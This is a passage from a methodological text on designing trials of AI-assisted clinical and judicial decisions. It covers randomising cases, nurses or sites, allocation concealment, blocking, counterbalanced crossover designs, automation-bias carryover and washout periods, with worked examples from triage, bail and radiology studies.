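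A trial could measure deskilling directly by randomly assigning endoscopists, or whole centres, to several months with AI or several months without it. Both groups would then work without AI during the same weeks, and the clinic would allocate patients regardless of group. A change in the patients or the season would affect both groups equally, so any difference beyond chance would be an effect of prior AI use on skill. Repeating the test a few months later would show whether any lost skill returns.

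Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each person works both with and without AI. If the only two orders are AI first and AI second, everyone working without AI in the second period has just used it, so there is no unexposed group to compare them with. To account for prior exposure, the trial needs a third group that works without AI throughout.

The study would also have to be fairly large. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power takes about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group, and more once the analysis accounts for differences in skill between endoscopists. For triage, written cases with reference answers make the final test much easier to run, but the months of exposure beforehand take as much effort as in colonoscopy.

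### Controlling exposure in the 40-nurse trial

The evaluator should ask each nurse whether she has used this tool, how often and how recently, and whether she has used other AI at work. A single yes-or-no question would put a nurse who tried a chatbot once in the same group as one who relies on a triage tool every shift. It is also worth asking how keen she is to use AI. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians' intention to use AI predicted how much they trusted individual recommendations, while their general trust in AI did not clearly do so. The evaluator should ask these questions before assigning anyone to an arm, because nurses who already know their arm may answer differently.

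The evaluator can then stratify, which means randomising separately within groups of nurses with similar experience. If 16 of the 40 have used a triage tool before, stratifying puts eight of them in each arm. Without stratifying, there is about a one-in-three chance that one arm gets at least four more of them than the other. Eight experienced nurses per arm are still far too few to show whether the tool helps experienced users more. If the hospital is about to introduce its first tool, it may be simpler to recruit only nurses who have never used one. Nurses who depend on a tool at work may also refuse to go without it, which can unbalance the arms later.

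Training should follow a script and be the same in both arms, except that the aided nurses use the tool on their practice cases. The tool should be wrong on those cases about as often as it usually is, and the nurses should see the right answers afterwards. For a tool that is wrong 20% of the time, that means two errors in ten practice cases.

Experimenters must also decide where the tool's errors fall in the main test. Suppose the tool is wrong on 12 of the 60 cases. If each nurse sees the cases in her own random order, about four of the 20 aided nurses will meet an error on their first case, and about two will meet none in their first ten. Random ordering averages over many possible first impressions but makes the results more variable. Experimenters can instead divide the cases into six sets of ten, with two errors in each, and shuffle the cases within each set so that every nurse has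 a similar experience. A real tool makes its errors on particular cases, so moving an error also moves a case, which may be a difficult one. The unaided nurses should therefore see the cases in the same orders as the aided nurses.

If the hospital wants to know how the tool performs in long-term use, the trial needs a run-in, a period of use before scoring begins. Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre for this reason, only about 21 per endoscopist. Random assignment should come before the run-in, and the unaided nurses should spend the same period rating cases without the tool. If all 40 nurses used the tool first and the evaluator then took it away from half of them, the trial would measure the 9 points in the example above instead of the 5.

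The length of the run-in should depend on what the evaluator expects to change. Nurses may learn the interface within 20 or 30 cases, and plotting their accuracy and decision times will show roughly when these measures level off. Nurses could take months to lose skill or to start disregarding more alerts. To measure those changes, a hospital has to keep some of its nurses without the tool for just as long.

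## Choosing whether to randomise cases, people or sites

If the evaluator randomises cases, each of the 40 nurses sees the tool's suggestion on a random half of her 60 cases. If the evaluator randomises people, 20 nurses have the tool throughout and 20 never have it. If the evaluator randomises sites, everyone at a given hospital is in the same arm. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 189 randomised people, 52 single decisions and 11 groups of people.

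### What each unit balances

Randomising cases compares each nurse with herself, so her skill and experience affect both arms equally. Randomising nurses can leave one arm with stronger nurses, but it lets both groups rate the same 60 cases. Randomising hospitals can also leave the arms with different staffing, training and local habits, because few trials include enough hospitals to balance these reliably by chance.

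Some invented figures show what this costs in precision. Suppose the AI raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. Nurses in the same hospital differ in accuracy with a standard deviation of 8 points, and hospital averages differ with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each design uses four hospitals, 40 nurses and 2,400 decisions:

| Unit | Each arm contains | Standard error of the AI's effect | Likely failure |
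|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 1,200 decisions by the same 40 nurses | 1.8 points | Aided cases change how a nurse handles later ones |
| Nurse | 20 nurses, half of each hospital's group | 3.1 points | One arm gets better nurses, or the arms talk to each other |
| Hospital | 2 hospitals with 10 nurses each | 5.9 points | Two hospitals per arm are too few to average out local differences |

Four hospitals are too few to show how much hospitals vary, so the 95% interval for the last row would extend about 25 points either side of the estimate, wider than the row suggests.

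Randomising cases would be the obvious choice if there were no interference, which occurs when the arm assigned to one decision affects another. A nurse who has seen the tool's suggestions may rate later cases differently even without it. Randomising nurses avoids this because nobody switches between arms, but nurses can still influence their colleagues' opinion of the tool. Real patients also compete for beds. If the tool leads aided nurses to send more patients to intensive care, the unaided nurses' patients may wait longer even though those nurses haven't changed how they rate cases. Randomising hospitals prevents both kinds of interference as long as the hospitals don't share staff or patients.

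### Why the next assignment should be random and hidden

Concealed random allocation assigns people or cases by chance, for example with a computer's random number generator, and hides each assignment from anyone who decides which person or case comes next until that decision is final. Suppose that, without concealment, a senior nurse knows the next patient will get the tool, and she thinks it is most useful for confusing patients. She may call a confusing patient first, perhaps without meaning to distort the trial, and the aided arm then fills up with harder cases.

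Alternation, which uses the AI for every other case, makes this easy because anyone who saw the last assignment knows the next one. It can also coincide with another pattern. If two nurses take turns at the triage desk, alternation gives one of them all the aided patients.

When birth dates or odd and even record numbers determine the groups, staff can often work out which group someone would join before deciding whether to include them. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, used birth dates to divide 68 clinicians among three written scenarios about AI. Those born on days 1 to 10 of a month read one scenario, those born on days 11 to 20 another, and the rest the third. The groups had 24, 21 and 23 people and did not differ significantly in specialty or experience with AI. The clinicians were answering a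 survey on a training course, so nobody had much reason to steer them towards a particular scenario. The same rule would be riskier in a trial where a head nurse recruits her own staff, knows their birthdays and wants the tool to succeed.

A random draw is no harder to arrange. For a case-level trial, the software can draw the arm and lock it when the nurse opens the case. Wang and Baiocchi mention odd or even medical record numbers as one way to store the assignment, but storing the result of a random draw in the record is safer. For a nurse-level trial, someone outside the team can hold the list and reveal each nurse's arm only after she has agreed to take part and answered the questions about her experience. She will soon notice whether she has the tool, but by then she can no longer choose her arm.

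### One judge and the even-numbered cases

The Dane County bail trial randomised cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) that a court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival. Staff calculated risk scores for every case but gave the judge a printout of them only if the case number was even. The printout rated the arrested person's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime, and recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release on a signed promise to return.

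Consecutive numbers are odd and even in turn, so this was a form of alternation. It was harder to manipulate than most alternation because only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which was coming next, so prosecutors couldn't time a charge to get or avoid a score. The two groups of cases also had similar backgrounds. The allocation was probably sound, although a random draw would have removed the need to rely on the clerk's discretion.

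The first year of the trial provided 1,891 cases, one for each arrested person. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without a score and 705 of the 948 with one. The score changed some decisions, but the stricter and more lenient changes cancelled out.

Researchers can observe the error of releasing someone who then commits a crime, but not the error of imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the trial can still give an exact estimate of how much the score changes the total error rate, even though it can't give the error rate either with or without the score.

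Their method relies on random assignment to make the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released the same in both arms, apart from chance. If the judge correctly releases more of these people in one arm, fewer of them must be getting unnecessary cash bail there. The published counts for new crimes are:

| | Without score | With score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and committed a crime | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
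| Released and committed no crime | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |

Visible errors fell by 1.1 points. Correct releases rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by the same amount. If both errors are equally serious, the total error rate was just under 2 points lower with the score. The 95% range runs from about a 9-point fall to a 6-point rise, so chance could easily explain the reduction. A court that considers unnecessary bail half as bad as a crime can halve the 0.7 before adding it to the 1.1.

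This shortcut doesn't work for an algorithm deciding alone, but the bounds mentioned earlier can cover any algorithm that researchers can run on the same cases, even one the judge never saw. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the bounds to test a large language model, which also did worse than the judge.

### Can a score affect the cases without one?

Both analyses assume that showing the score in one case doesn't influence the judge's decision in another. Imai and colleagues consider this reasonable because they included only each person's first arrest during the trial. That stops a person's earlier hearing from affecting a later one, but the same judge decided all 1,891 cases and could carry habits from one to the next.

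Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, dispute the assumption. In their model, the judge has a default decision for each case. If the algorithm recommends something else, the judge switches with a probability that they call responsiveness. They suggest that it depends on the judge's experience in earlier cases:

- Responsiveness rises with the share of cases that come with a score. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees scores only half the time may give them little weight.
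- It falls as the algorithm flags more people as high-risk, because the judge has a limited capacity to act on warnings.
- It falls as the judge sees the algorithm make more errors.

Experimenters influence all of these when they choose how many cases get a score, where to set the threshold for a high-risk flag and which algorithm to test. Observed errors probably mattered least in Dane County, because crimes and missed court dates become known long after the hearing.

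Suppose an algorithm recommends cash bail for 40% of people and a judge without it would impose cash bail on 20%. If the judge's responsiveness is 0.3 plus 0.4 times the share of cases with a score, the algorithm raises the use of cash bail by

(0.3 + 0.4 × 1) × 20 = 14 points when every case has a score

(0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5) × 20 = 10 points when half of the cases do

A trial that randomises cases measures an effect of 10 points, but a court that adopts the score for everyone gets 14. Such a trial can also overstate the effect. If responsiveness is 0.3 minus 0.4 times the share of cases in which the judge sees a high-risk flag, and the algorithm flags 40% of people, the trial measures 4.4 points and a court that adopts the score for everyone gets 2.8.

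Imai and colleagues found no evidence of spillover between cases but acknowledged, as Wang and Baiocchi point out, that their test may have lacked the power to detect it. Raji and Liu make a more basic objection. The test depends on the order of the cases with and without scores, so it could detect whether seeing a score in one case affected the judge's decision in the next. But after a few hundred cases, the share with a score is close to half in any order. If the judge's responsiveness to scores depends on that share, it stays nearly constant too, and the test couldn't detect the effect even with ten times as many cases. To detect it, a trial would have to give different judges different shares, and Dane County had only one judge.

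Raji and Liu also used the trial's data to simulate judges who follow their model. Giving one simulated judge every score and another none, instead of giving each half the scores, changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. Non-white women were the smallest group, with 154 cases, so the tenfold change is a poor guide to the typical bias. The simulations also assume the model is correct, so they can't show that the real judge behaved this way.

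The Dane County result is therefore best understood as the effect of giving a judge the score in half the cases. It is decent evidence that the score made little difference under those conditions, but weaker evidence about the score's effect in a court that uses it in every case.

### How far case-level randomisation can miss

Wang and Baiocchi calculate the bias under each of their three models of changing reliance. The model of growing automation bias applies to decisions with two options, such as "urgent" and "not urgent". Nurses agree with the tool more often as soon as they see its advice, and more often still as they get used to it. In a long experiment that randomises cases, the estimate of the AI's effect is off by

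−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

- p is the share of cases on which nurses get the AI.
- μ is the probability that its advice is right.
- β is the further rise in agreement, after the immediate one, among nurses who have had the AI on every case for a long time.

The factor 1 − p appears because nurses who get the AI on half their cases develop only half the habit. The factor 2μ − 1 converts agreement into accuracy. With two options, a nurse is right with probability μ when agreeing with the AI and 1 − μ when disagreeing, so each extra point of agreement adds μ − (1 − μ) = 2μ − 1 points of accuracy.

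Suppose that p = 0.5, μ = 0.8 and β = 0.2, that seeing the advice immediately raises agreement by 0.1, and that unaided nurses would give the same answer as the tool in 60% of cases. In the long run:

| Decisions | Agreement with the tool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 60% | 56% |
| With the AI, by nurses who get it on half of their cases | 80% | 68% |
| With the AI, by nurses who always get it | 90% | 74% |

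The true long-run gain from giving nurses the tool on every case is 74 − 56 = 18 points. Randomising cases compares the top two rows and gives an estimate of 68 − 56 = 12 points, which is 6 points too low. The formula gives the same shortfall, since −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.06.

The bias is smaller in a short trial because the habit takes time to form. If each new case accounts for a tenth of a nurse's accumulated exposure, the average bias over 60 cases is about 5 points. The evaluator could also show the suggestion on 90% of cases, which would cut the long-run bias to 1.2 points. But this would leave only 240 unaided decisions and raise the standard error from 1.8 to about 3.1 points, the same as for randomising nurses. It would also increase the risk that nurses get worse at working without the tool, an effect the model leaves out.

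A more doubtful assumption is that agreement doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. In the example, unaided nurses give the same answer as the tool in 60% of cases, whether the tool is right or wrong. Real nurses would surely agree more often when it is right. Habit may also affect their response to good and bad advice differently. Suppose nurses accept all the right suggestions from the start, and long use only makes them accept wrong ones more often, by 20 percentage points if they always have the tool and 10 if they have it half the time. Since a fifth of the suggestions are wrong, accuracy falls by 4 points in the first group and 2 in the second. Randomising cases then makes the tool look 2 points better than it is.

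Wang and Baiocchi's other models also give biases in different directions. With the same values of p and μ and an equally strong habit (β = −0.2), the tool looks 1.2 points too good in the long run if nurses increasingly disregard alerts. If calibration improves and β = 0.2, the tool looks 10 points worse than it is. An evaluator who doesn't know how the nurses' behaviour will change can't correct the estimate afterwards.

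### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge randomises people to different start and stop times. In the 40-nurse trial, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator divides each nurse's 60 cases into four blocks of 15.
2. Some randomly chosen nurses have the AI in every block, and others never have it.
3. Other nurses start without it, get it in block 2, 3 or 4, and then keep it.
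4. The remaining nurses start with it, lose it in block 2, 3 or 4, and don't get it back.

With five nurses in each group, the schedule is:

| Group | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Start in 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Start in 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start in 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Stop in 2 | AI | – | – | – |
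| Stop in 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop in 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |

The evaluator compares groups within the same block, so practice and fatigue affect both sides of each comparison. In block 3, the average accuracies of these groups give the four exposure effects defined earlier:

| Effect | Comparison in block 3 |
|---|---|
| Global | Always and Stop in 4, minus Never and Start in 4 |
| Immediate | Start in 3, minus Never and Start in 4 |
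| Habituation | Always and Stop in 4, minus Start in 3 |
| Skilling | Stop in 3, minus Never and Start in 4 |

The Stop in 4 group can join the Always group here because both have had the AI on every case so far. The Start in 4 group can join the Never group because neither has had it on any. This works only if future switches don't affect present behaviour, so the evaluator shouldn't tell nurses when they will gain or lose the tool. A nurse who knows she is about to lose it might start practising without it.

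Equal groups are easy to explain but not the most efficient. Wang and Baiocchi derive group sizes that minimise the worst-case error across all four effects. For 40 nurses and four blocks, their formula gives about seven nurses who never have the AI, six who always have it, five or six who start using it at each possible start time, and three or four who stop at each possible stop time. The group that never has the AI is the largest because it contributes to three of the four comparisons. Allowing switches at every case instead of every block would create 120 groups, three times the number of nurses.

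### The price in precision

The design gets less efficient as the trial goes on. In block 4 of the schedule, the global effect is estimated by comparing the five nurses in the Always group with the five in the Never group. With the invented figures used above, the standard error in that block is about 8.8 points. It would be 4.4 points if the evaluator had given 20 nurses the tool throughout and another 20 no tool. That simpler design is better for an evaluator who only wants the global effect.

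Wang and Baiocchi also ran simulations to compare the double wedge with case-level randomisation. They measured total error, which combines bias with random variation, in the estimated global effect. Under growing automation bias, the double wedge had lower total error only with more than about this many decision-makers:

| Carryover from earlier exposure (β) | Decision-makers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,678 |
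| 0.1 | 833 |
| 0.2 | 175 |

When carryover is weak, case-level randomisation has little bias, so the double wedge does better only if the trial is large enough to make up for its lower precision. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers, fewer than even the lowest of these thresholds. The thresholds also depend on how behaviour changes. When calibration improved over time, the double wedge did better above about 260 people at a carryover of 0.1. When people increasingly disregarded alerts, it needed more than 5,800 people to do better, even with strong carryover.

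These results don't rule out the double wedge for smaller trials. It can estimate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects, which case-level randomisation can't separate without further assumptions. But 40 nurses are too few to estimate these effects with useful precision, so an evaluator who needs the estimates should probably recruit several hundred people or study just one effect.

### Choosing for a triage trial

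For the 40-nurse trial, randomising nurses seems best. The hospital wants to know what will happen if its nurses have the tool on every case, and nurses who rate written cases separately are unlikely to affect each other.

Randomising cases would have lower total error if its bias were small enough. Total error is the square root of bias² + standard error², so with standard errors of 1.8 and 3.1 points, the two designs break even when

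bias = √(3.1² − 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points

In the automation-bias model with p = 0.5 and μ = 0.8, the long-run bias reaches 2.5 points when β is about 0.08. Case-level randomisation is therefore the better choice if the evaluator expects long use to raise agreement by less than about 8 points. That expectation may be reasonable for a short session, especially if the nurses already know the tool well, but a small pilot can't measure β accurately enough to confirm it.

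Case-level randomisation also suits trials with few people and many cases. The Dane County trial had one judge, so randomising cases was the only way to compare decisions with and without the score over the same period. Case-level randomisation is also the right design if a hospital plans to show suggestions for only some patients, because nurses in the trial then see suggestions about as often as they would in practice.

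An evaluator who can't decide between randomising cases and randomising people can combine them. For example, 12 nurses could always have the AI, 12 could never have it and 16 could have it on a random half of their cases. If exposure to the tool doesn't matter, the group of 16 should be as accurate on their aided cases as the nurses who always have the AI. With so few nurses, the standard error of that comparison is about 4 points, so the evaluator could easily miss even the 6-point gap in the automation-bias example.

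Site-level randomisation makes sense when interference between nurses is likely to be a bigger problem than the loss of precision. This is more common with real patients than with written cases. Nurses on the same shift discuss patients, see each other's screens and compete for the same beds, so a hospital may be unable to keep the aided and unaided arms separate. Wang and Baiocchi advise choosing sites that are unlikely to affect each other.

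A trial that randomises sites needs as many sites as the evaluator can recruit, and adding nurses at each site is a poor substitute. If only one of two hospitals gets the tool, choosing that hospital at random adds almost nothing, because any difference in results could come from the hospitals themselves. With only one or two hospitals, it is usually better to randomise nurses, ask them not to discuss the tool, and record which of them worked together.

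## Blocking, order and crossover designs

With only 40 nurses, random assignment can easily put more of the best nurses in one arm. Blocking reduces this risk by grouping similar nurses, cases or sessions and comparing the arms within each group. Stratification, described earlier, is blocking applied to people. In a crossover design, each nurse works both with and without the AI, so the evaluator can compare her with herself.

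### Blocking the 40 nurses

Suppose ten nurses come from each of four hospitals, and half of the 40 have at least five years of triage experience. The evaluator sorts them into eight blocks by hospital and experience, then randomly draws who gets the AI within each block. The result might be:

| Hospital | Experienced, AI / no AI | Less experienced, AI / no AI | All, AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
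| North | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 5 / 5 |
| South | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 5 |
| East | 3 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 5 / 5 |
| West | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 5 / 5 |
| Total | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 20 / 20 |

The five experienced nurses at East can't be split evenly between the two arms, so a coin toss decides which arm gets the extra one. The other arm gets the extra one at West. The less experienced nurses fill the remaining places, so every hospital still has five nurses in each arm.

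Blocking prevents the chance imbalance in experience described earlier and makes the estimate more precise. If experienced nurses score 10 points higher and scores within a hospital have a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier examples, removing the variation due to experience lowers the standard error of the AI's effect from 3.1 to 2.7 points. Without blocking, the same precision would require about 14 more nurses. The analysis must also compare nurses within blocks, because ignoring the blocks makes the confidence interval too wide.

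A variable is worth blocking on if it strongly predicts accuracy, has only a few levels, and is known before participants are assigned to arms. Experience usually qualifies, and it can also change the effect of the AI. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans with and without AI. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. The three least experienced radiologists rated these places as certainly clear 63% of the time without AI but only 23% of the time with it. The three most experienced did so 63% of the time either way. With three people in each group, the difference may partly reflect individual habits, but an arm with too many novices could distort the estimate of how often a tool misleads its users.

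Hospitals are worth blocking on because they differ in training and local habits. The evaluator can also block on whether a nurse takes part before or after a shift, as long as the nurse books her slot before learning which arm she is in. Case difficulty varies between cases rather than nurses, so if all 40 nurses rate the same 60 cases, difficulty is the same in both arms and doesn't need blocking. It matters once the evaluator splits the cases into sets, as a crossover design often requires.

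A short unaided test measures accuracy directly but is too noisy to be a good blocking variable. A score on ten cases has a standard error of about 14 points, much larger than the 8-point spread between nurses, so blocking on it would sort the nurses mostly by luck.

Blocking on every trait fails because the blocks become too small. Adding shift and previous AI use to hospital and experience would create 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 blocks for 40 nurses. If the nurses fell into these blocks at random, about 12 of them would be alone in their block, and a coin toss would decide their arm just as it would without blocking. About 15 blocks would contain an odd number of nurses. If the evaluator tossed a separate coin for each leftover nurse, the arms could end up with 23 and 17 nurses. For this trial, hospital and experience are probably enough, and the evaluator can record the other traits for the analysis.

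### What people gain and lose as their own comparison

In radiology, a reader is a person who interprets images. In a reader study, several readers judge the same cases with and without AI. The study is fully crossed if every reader judges every case both ways. This design gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, according to *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on testing software that marks suspicious areas in medical images.

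The gain in precision is large because a skilled nurse is skilled in both conditions and a hard case is hard in both. If the 40 nurses rated all 60 cases twice, once with the AI and once without, the standard error would range from about 0.7 points, if nurses nearly always gave the same answer to the same case under the same conditions, to about 1.3 points, if they were very inconsistent. With two separate groups of 20 nurses, each rating the cases once, the standard error is 3.1 points.

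However, a nurse's second rating of a case is not independent of her first. She may remember the case and repeat her earlier answer. Practice may have made her better at using the urgency scale and the answer form. She may also keep looking for the warning signs that the AI pointed out in the first session, an effect called carryover. These problems need different solutions, and a gap between the sessions does little to reduce the effect of practice.

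### When every unaided session comes first

In many reader studies, everyone reads the cases unaided first, waits a few weeks, and then reads them again with AI. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells against a countdown worked in this order. If τ is the effect of the AI and s is the change that the second session would have brought without it, comparing the sessions estimates τ + s, and no analysis of the scores can separate τ from s.

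*Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* (Ramli Hamid, Ab Mumin et al., 2025) used this order with two radiologists and two trainees in Malaysia. All four read 434 mammograms without AI, waited six weeks and read them again with AI. The images came in random order, so the same ones didn't always come late in a session, but the session without AI always came first. Average sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) rose from 89.2% to 90.0%, and average specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) rose from 57.2% to 62.2%.

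The published table doesn't support the abstract's claim of significant improvements for every group on every measure. The p-values for the average changes run from 0.14 to 0.31, so none of them is significant, and one trainee's sensitivity fell from 87.2% to 84.0%. Even a significant improvement would have been hard to attribute to the AI, because by the second session each reader had already classified 434 mammograms for the study and the trainees had received six more weeks of training.

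A washout, a gap meant to let memory and carryover fade, therefore can't fix the problem with this order. It weakens readers' memory of particular images, but they don't forget how to use the form, and they keep learning from ordinary work. For trainees, a longer washout may even increase s. Researchers can measure s by adding a control group that repeats the cases without AI, or by giving some readers the AI first.

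### The aortic dissection study and its reordered worklist

*Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* (Cotena, Ayobi and colleagues, 2024) used the same order to study aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Cotena and several colleagues work for the company that makes the AI. Three radiologists read 100 chest scans without AI and, a month later, with it. In the main analysis, which covered 95 of the scans, accuracy was about 98% in both sessions, but the average reading time fell from 21.2 to 14.2 seconds per scan. Practice or memory of the scans may explain some of that reduction.

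The headline result was that the average wait before a radiologist had assessed a dissection fell by 68%, from 15.8 to 5.1 minutes. Nobody measured this wait in a hospital. Cotena and colleagues assumed that all the scans arrived at once and added up the reading times:

wait for the nth scan = reading time of scan 1 + reading time of scan 2 + … + reading time of scan n

In the unaided session, the scans came in random order. In the aided session, the AI also moved the scans it had flagged to the top of the list. It flagged 33 of the 35 dissections and nothing else, so these scans took the first 33 places. Their average position moved from about 48th to 17th. Multiplying position by average reading time gives a rough idea of how much the reordering contributed:

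| | Average position | Seconds per scan | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, unaided speed | 48 | 21.2 | 17 minutes |
| Random order, aided speed | 48 | 14.2 | 11 minutes |
| Flagged scans first, unaided speed | 17 | 21.2 | 6 minutes |
| Flagged scans first, aided speed | 17 | 14.2 | 4 minutes |

Reordering alone would cut the wait by about 65%, nearly all of the reported reduction. This would help a hospital with a backlog even if radiologists read no faster. But it helps flagged patients by making others wait longer, and the benefit would be smaller where scans arrive one at a time and radiologists read them promptly.

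The new order may also have affected the reading times. A radiologist who has just seen 33 flagged scans in a row can guess that the remaining ones are mostly clear, and may read them faster. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the marks on the images, the order of the list and the second session. The average wait across all 95 scans fell by 27%. Reordering can't explain much of this, because moving one patient up moves others down, but practice could. For one of the three radiologists, the average wait didn't fall at all.

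### Splitting the cases into two sets

The aneurysm study had a better design. Kim and colleagues randomly divided the 20 scans into two sets of ten. In each session, the radiologists read one set with AI and the other without. At least four weeks later (45 days on average), they read both sets again with the conditions swapped. Because each session included both conditions, practice gained between sessions helped both equally. The sets didn't need to be equally hard, because every scan was read both ways.

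On average, the radiologists took 136 seconds per scan with AI and 179 without it. Practice between sessions can't explain this difference, though it might explain the one in the dissection study. The radiologists also caught 97% of the aneurysms with AI and 88% without it. Specificity was 79% in both conditions.

One weakness of the design is that each radiologist worked with and without AI in the same session, so habits formed in one condition had no time to fade before the other. Before the first session, the radiologists also saw five sample scans on which the AI was right, chosen partly to build trust in it. These examples may have made them more willing to believe its false alarms, but they don't confound the comparison between aided and unaided readings of the same scans.

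The FDA describes the same arrangement of cases as one form of crossover design and says that session effects cancel out in it. The FDA also recommends randomising readers, cases and reading conditions.

### Two case sets and two orders

For the triage trial, the evaluator can run the two conditions in separate sessions and show each nurse every case only once. The first step is to split the 60 cases into two similar sets, A and B. The evaluator sorts the cases by reference urgency level, pairs cases that nurses in a pilot found about equally hard, and tosses a coin to decide which case in each pair goes into set A.

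Each nurse then rates one set with the AI and the other without it. Nurses can use the AI for either set and in either the first or second session, which makes four sequences. The evaluator randomly assigns ten nurses to each sequence, five experienced and five less experienced.

Let m be the average accuracy on set A in the first session without AI. Working in the second session adds s, having set B instead of set A adds c, and having the AI adds τ. The expected accuracies are:

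| Sequence | First session | Second session | Aided minus unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A without AI: m | B with AI: m + s + c + τ | τ + s + c |
| 2 | B without AI: m + c | A with AI: m + s + τ | τ + s − c |
| 3 | A with AI: m + τ | B without AI: m + s + c | τ − s − c |
| 4 | B with AI: m + c + τ | A without AI: m + s | τ − s + c |

Averaging the last column gives

[(τ + s + c) + (τ + s − c) + (τ − s − c) + (τ − s + c)] / 4 = 4τ / 4 = τ

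Each of s and c appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so both cancel. Giving different people different orders so that order effects cancel is called counterbalancing. The evaluator doesn't need to know how large the session and case-set effects are, or why they occur.

Suppose m is 70%, practice adds 4 points in the second session, set B is harder by 6 points (so c = −6), and the AI adds 5. The four sequences give differences of 3, 15, 7 and −5 points. An evaluator who used only the second sequence would report three times the true effect, and one who used only the fourth would conclude that the AI does harm. The average of the four is 20 / 4 = 5 points, which is the true effect.

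The cancellation depends on weighting the four differences equally. If many more nurses finish one sequence than another, the evaluator should average the four differences instead of pooling all the decisions. The cancellation also assumes that practice adds the same amount with and without the AI. If the AI's effect is 5 points in the first session and 7 in the second, the design estimates the average, 6, which is reasonable to report if the evaluator describes it as an average across sessions.

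### When earlier AI use changes later unaided work

Half of the nurses do their unaided session after using the AI. If that experience changes their unaided accuracy by λ, the skilling effect defined earlier, the unaided scores in sequences 3 and 4 both rise by λ and their differences fall by λ:

[(τ + s + c) + (τ + s − c) + (τ − s − c − λ) + (τ − s + c − λ)] / 4 = τ − λ/2

The estimate is off by −λ/2, because only half of the unaided sessions follow sessions with the AI. If nurses perform 4 points worse unaided after using the tool, λ is −4 and a true effect of 5 points appears as 7. If they learn from its suggestions and perform 4 points better unaided, the same effect appears as 3, so the estimate understates the benefit of a tool that nurses learn from.

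Recruiting more nurses doesn't reduce the bias. A gap between sessions may reduce it if the cause is a temporary habit, such as waiting for the suggestion before thinking about the case. It won't remove what nurses have learnt, and it will help little if they use a similar tool at work in the meantime.

An evaluator can estimate λ by comparing nurses who use the AI first with nurses who use it second. Both groups do one aided and one unaided session, so without carryover their average accuracy over the two sessions should be the same. With carryover, the averages differ by λ/2. But this compares different nurses, 20 in each group, with a standard error of 3.1 points, so the standard error for λ is about 6 points. A nonsignificant result therefore does little to rule out a carryover of 4 points.

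It is better to decide beforehand how much carryover is plausible. The crossover has a standard error of about 1.8 points, because each nurse's skill cancels out. Assigning 20 nurses to each arm for the whole trial has a standard error of 3.1 points but avoids carryover. The two designs have equal total error, as measured in the previous section, when the crossover's bias is about 2.5 points, which means a λ of about 5 points in either direction.

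Thirty aided cases are unlikely to change unaided accuracy by that much, so the crossover looks like the better choice for measuring how the tool performs when nurses first use it. It also avoids switching the AI on and off from case to case. But 30 aided cases can't show what happens after months of use. If nurses have a long run-in with the tool, carryover becomes a much greater risk, and it is safer to keep each nurse in one arm.

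### What memory does to a repeated case

The four-sequence design above never repeats a case, but a fully crossed study does, and memory can then distort the result even if the order is perfectly counterbalanced. Suppose nurses remember a fraction r of the cases in the second session and simply repeat their first answers to them. Ignoring other effects, the first session shows the full effect τ. In the second session, some aided answers are copies of unaided ones and some unaided answers are copies of aided ones, so the difference shrinks to (1 − 2r)τ. The average of the two sessions is

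[τ + (1 − 2r)τ] / 2 = (1 − r)τ

If nurses copy 20% of their answers, a true effect of 5 points appears as 4. Counterbalancing doesn't remove this bias because copying shrinks the difference between aided and unaided scores in both orders. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, a survey of 100 articles, notes a lack of research on how much counterbalancing reduces memory bias.

A nurse who remembers being unsure about a case may also think about it after the session, or discuss it with a colleague, and come back with a better answer. This improvement acts like practice, so counterbalancing controls for it if aided and unaided answers improve equally.

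### How long a washout should last

Washout periods vary widely between studies. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 reader studies. Four had no washout and let readers revise their first answers after seeing the AI's output, a method the next section covers. Four others didn't report how they dealt with repeated readings, and two used randomisation to keep readers from seeing the same images twice. The review gives a range of one week to six months for the rest, but its table also lists a study that waited two to six hours. About half of the 34 waited roughly a month.

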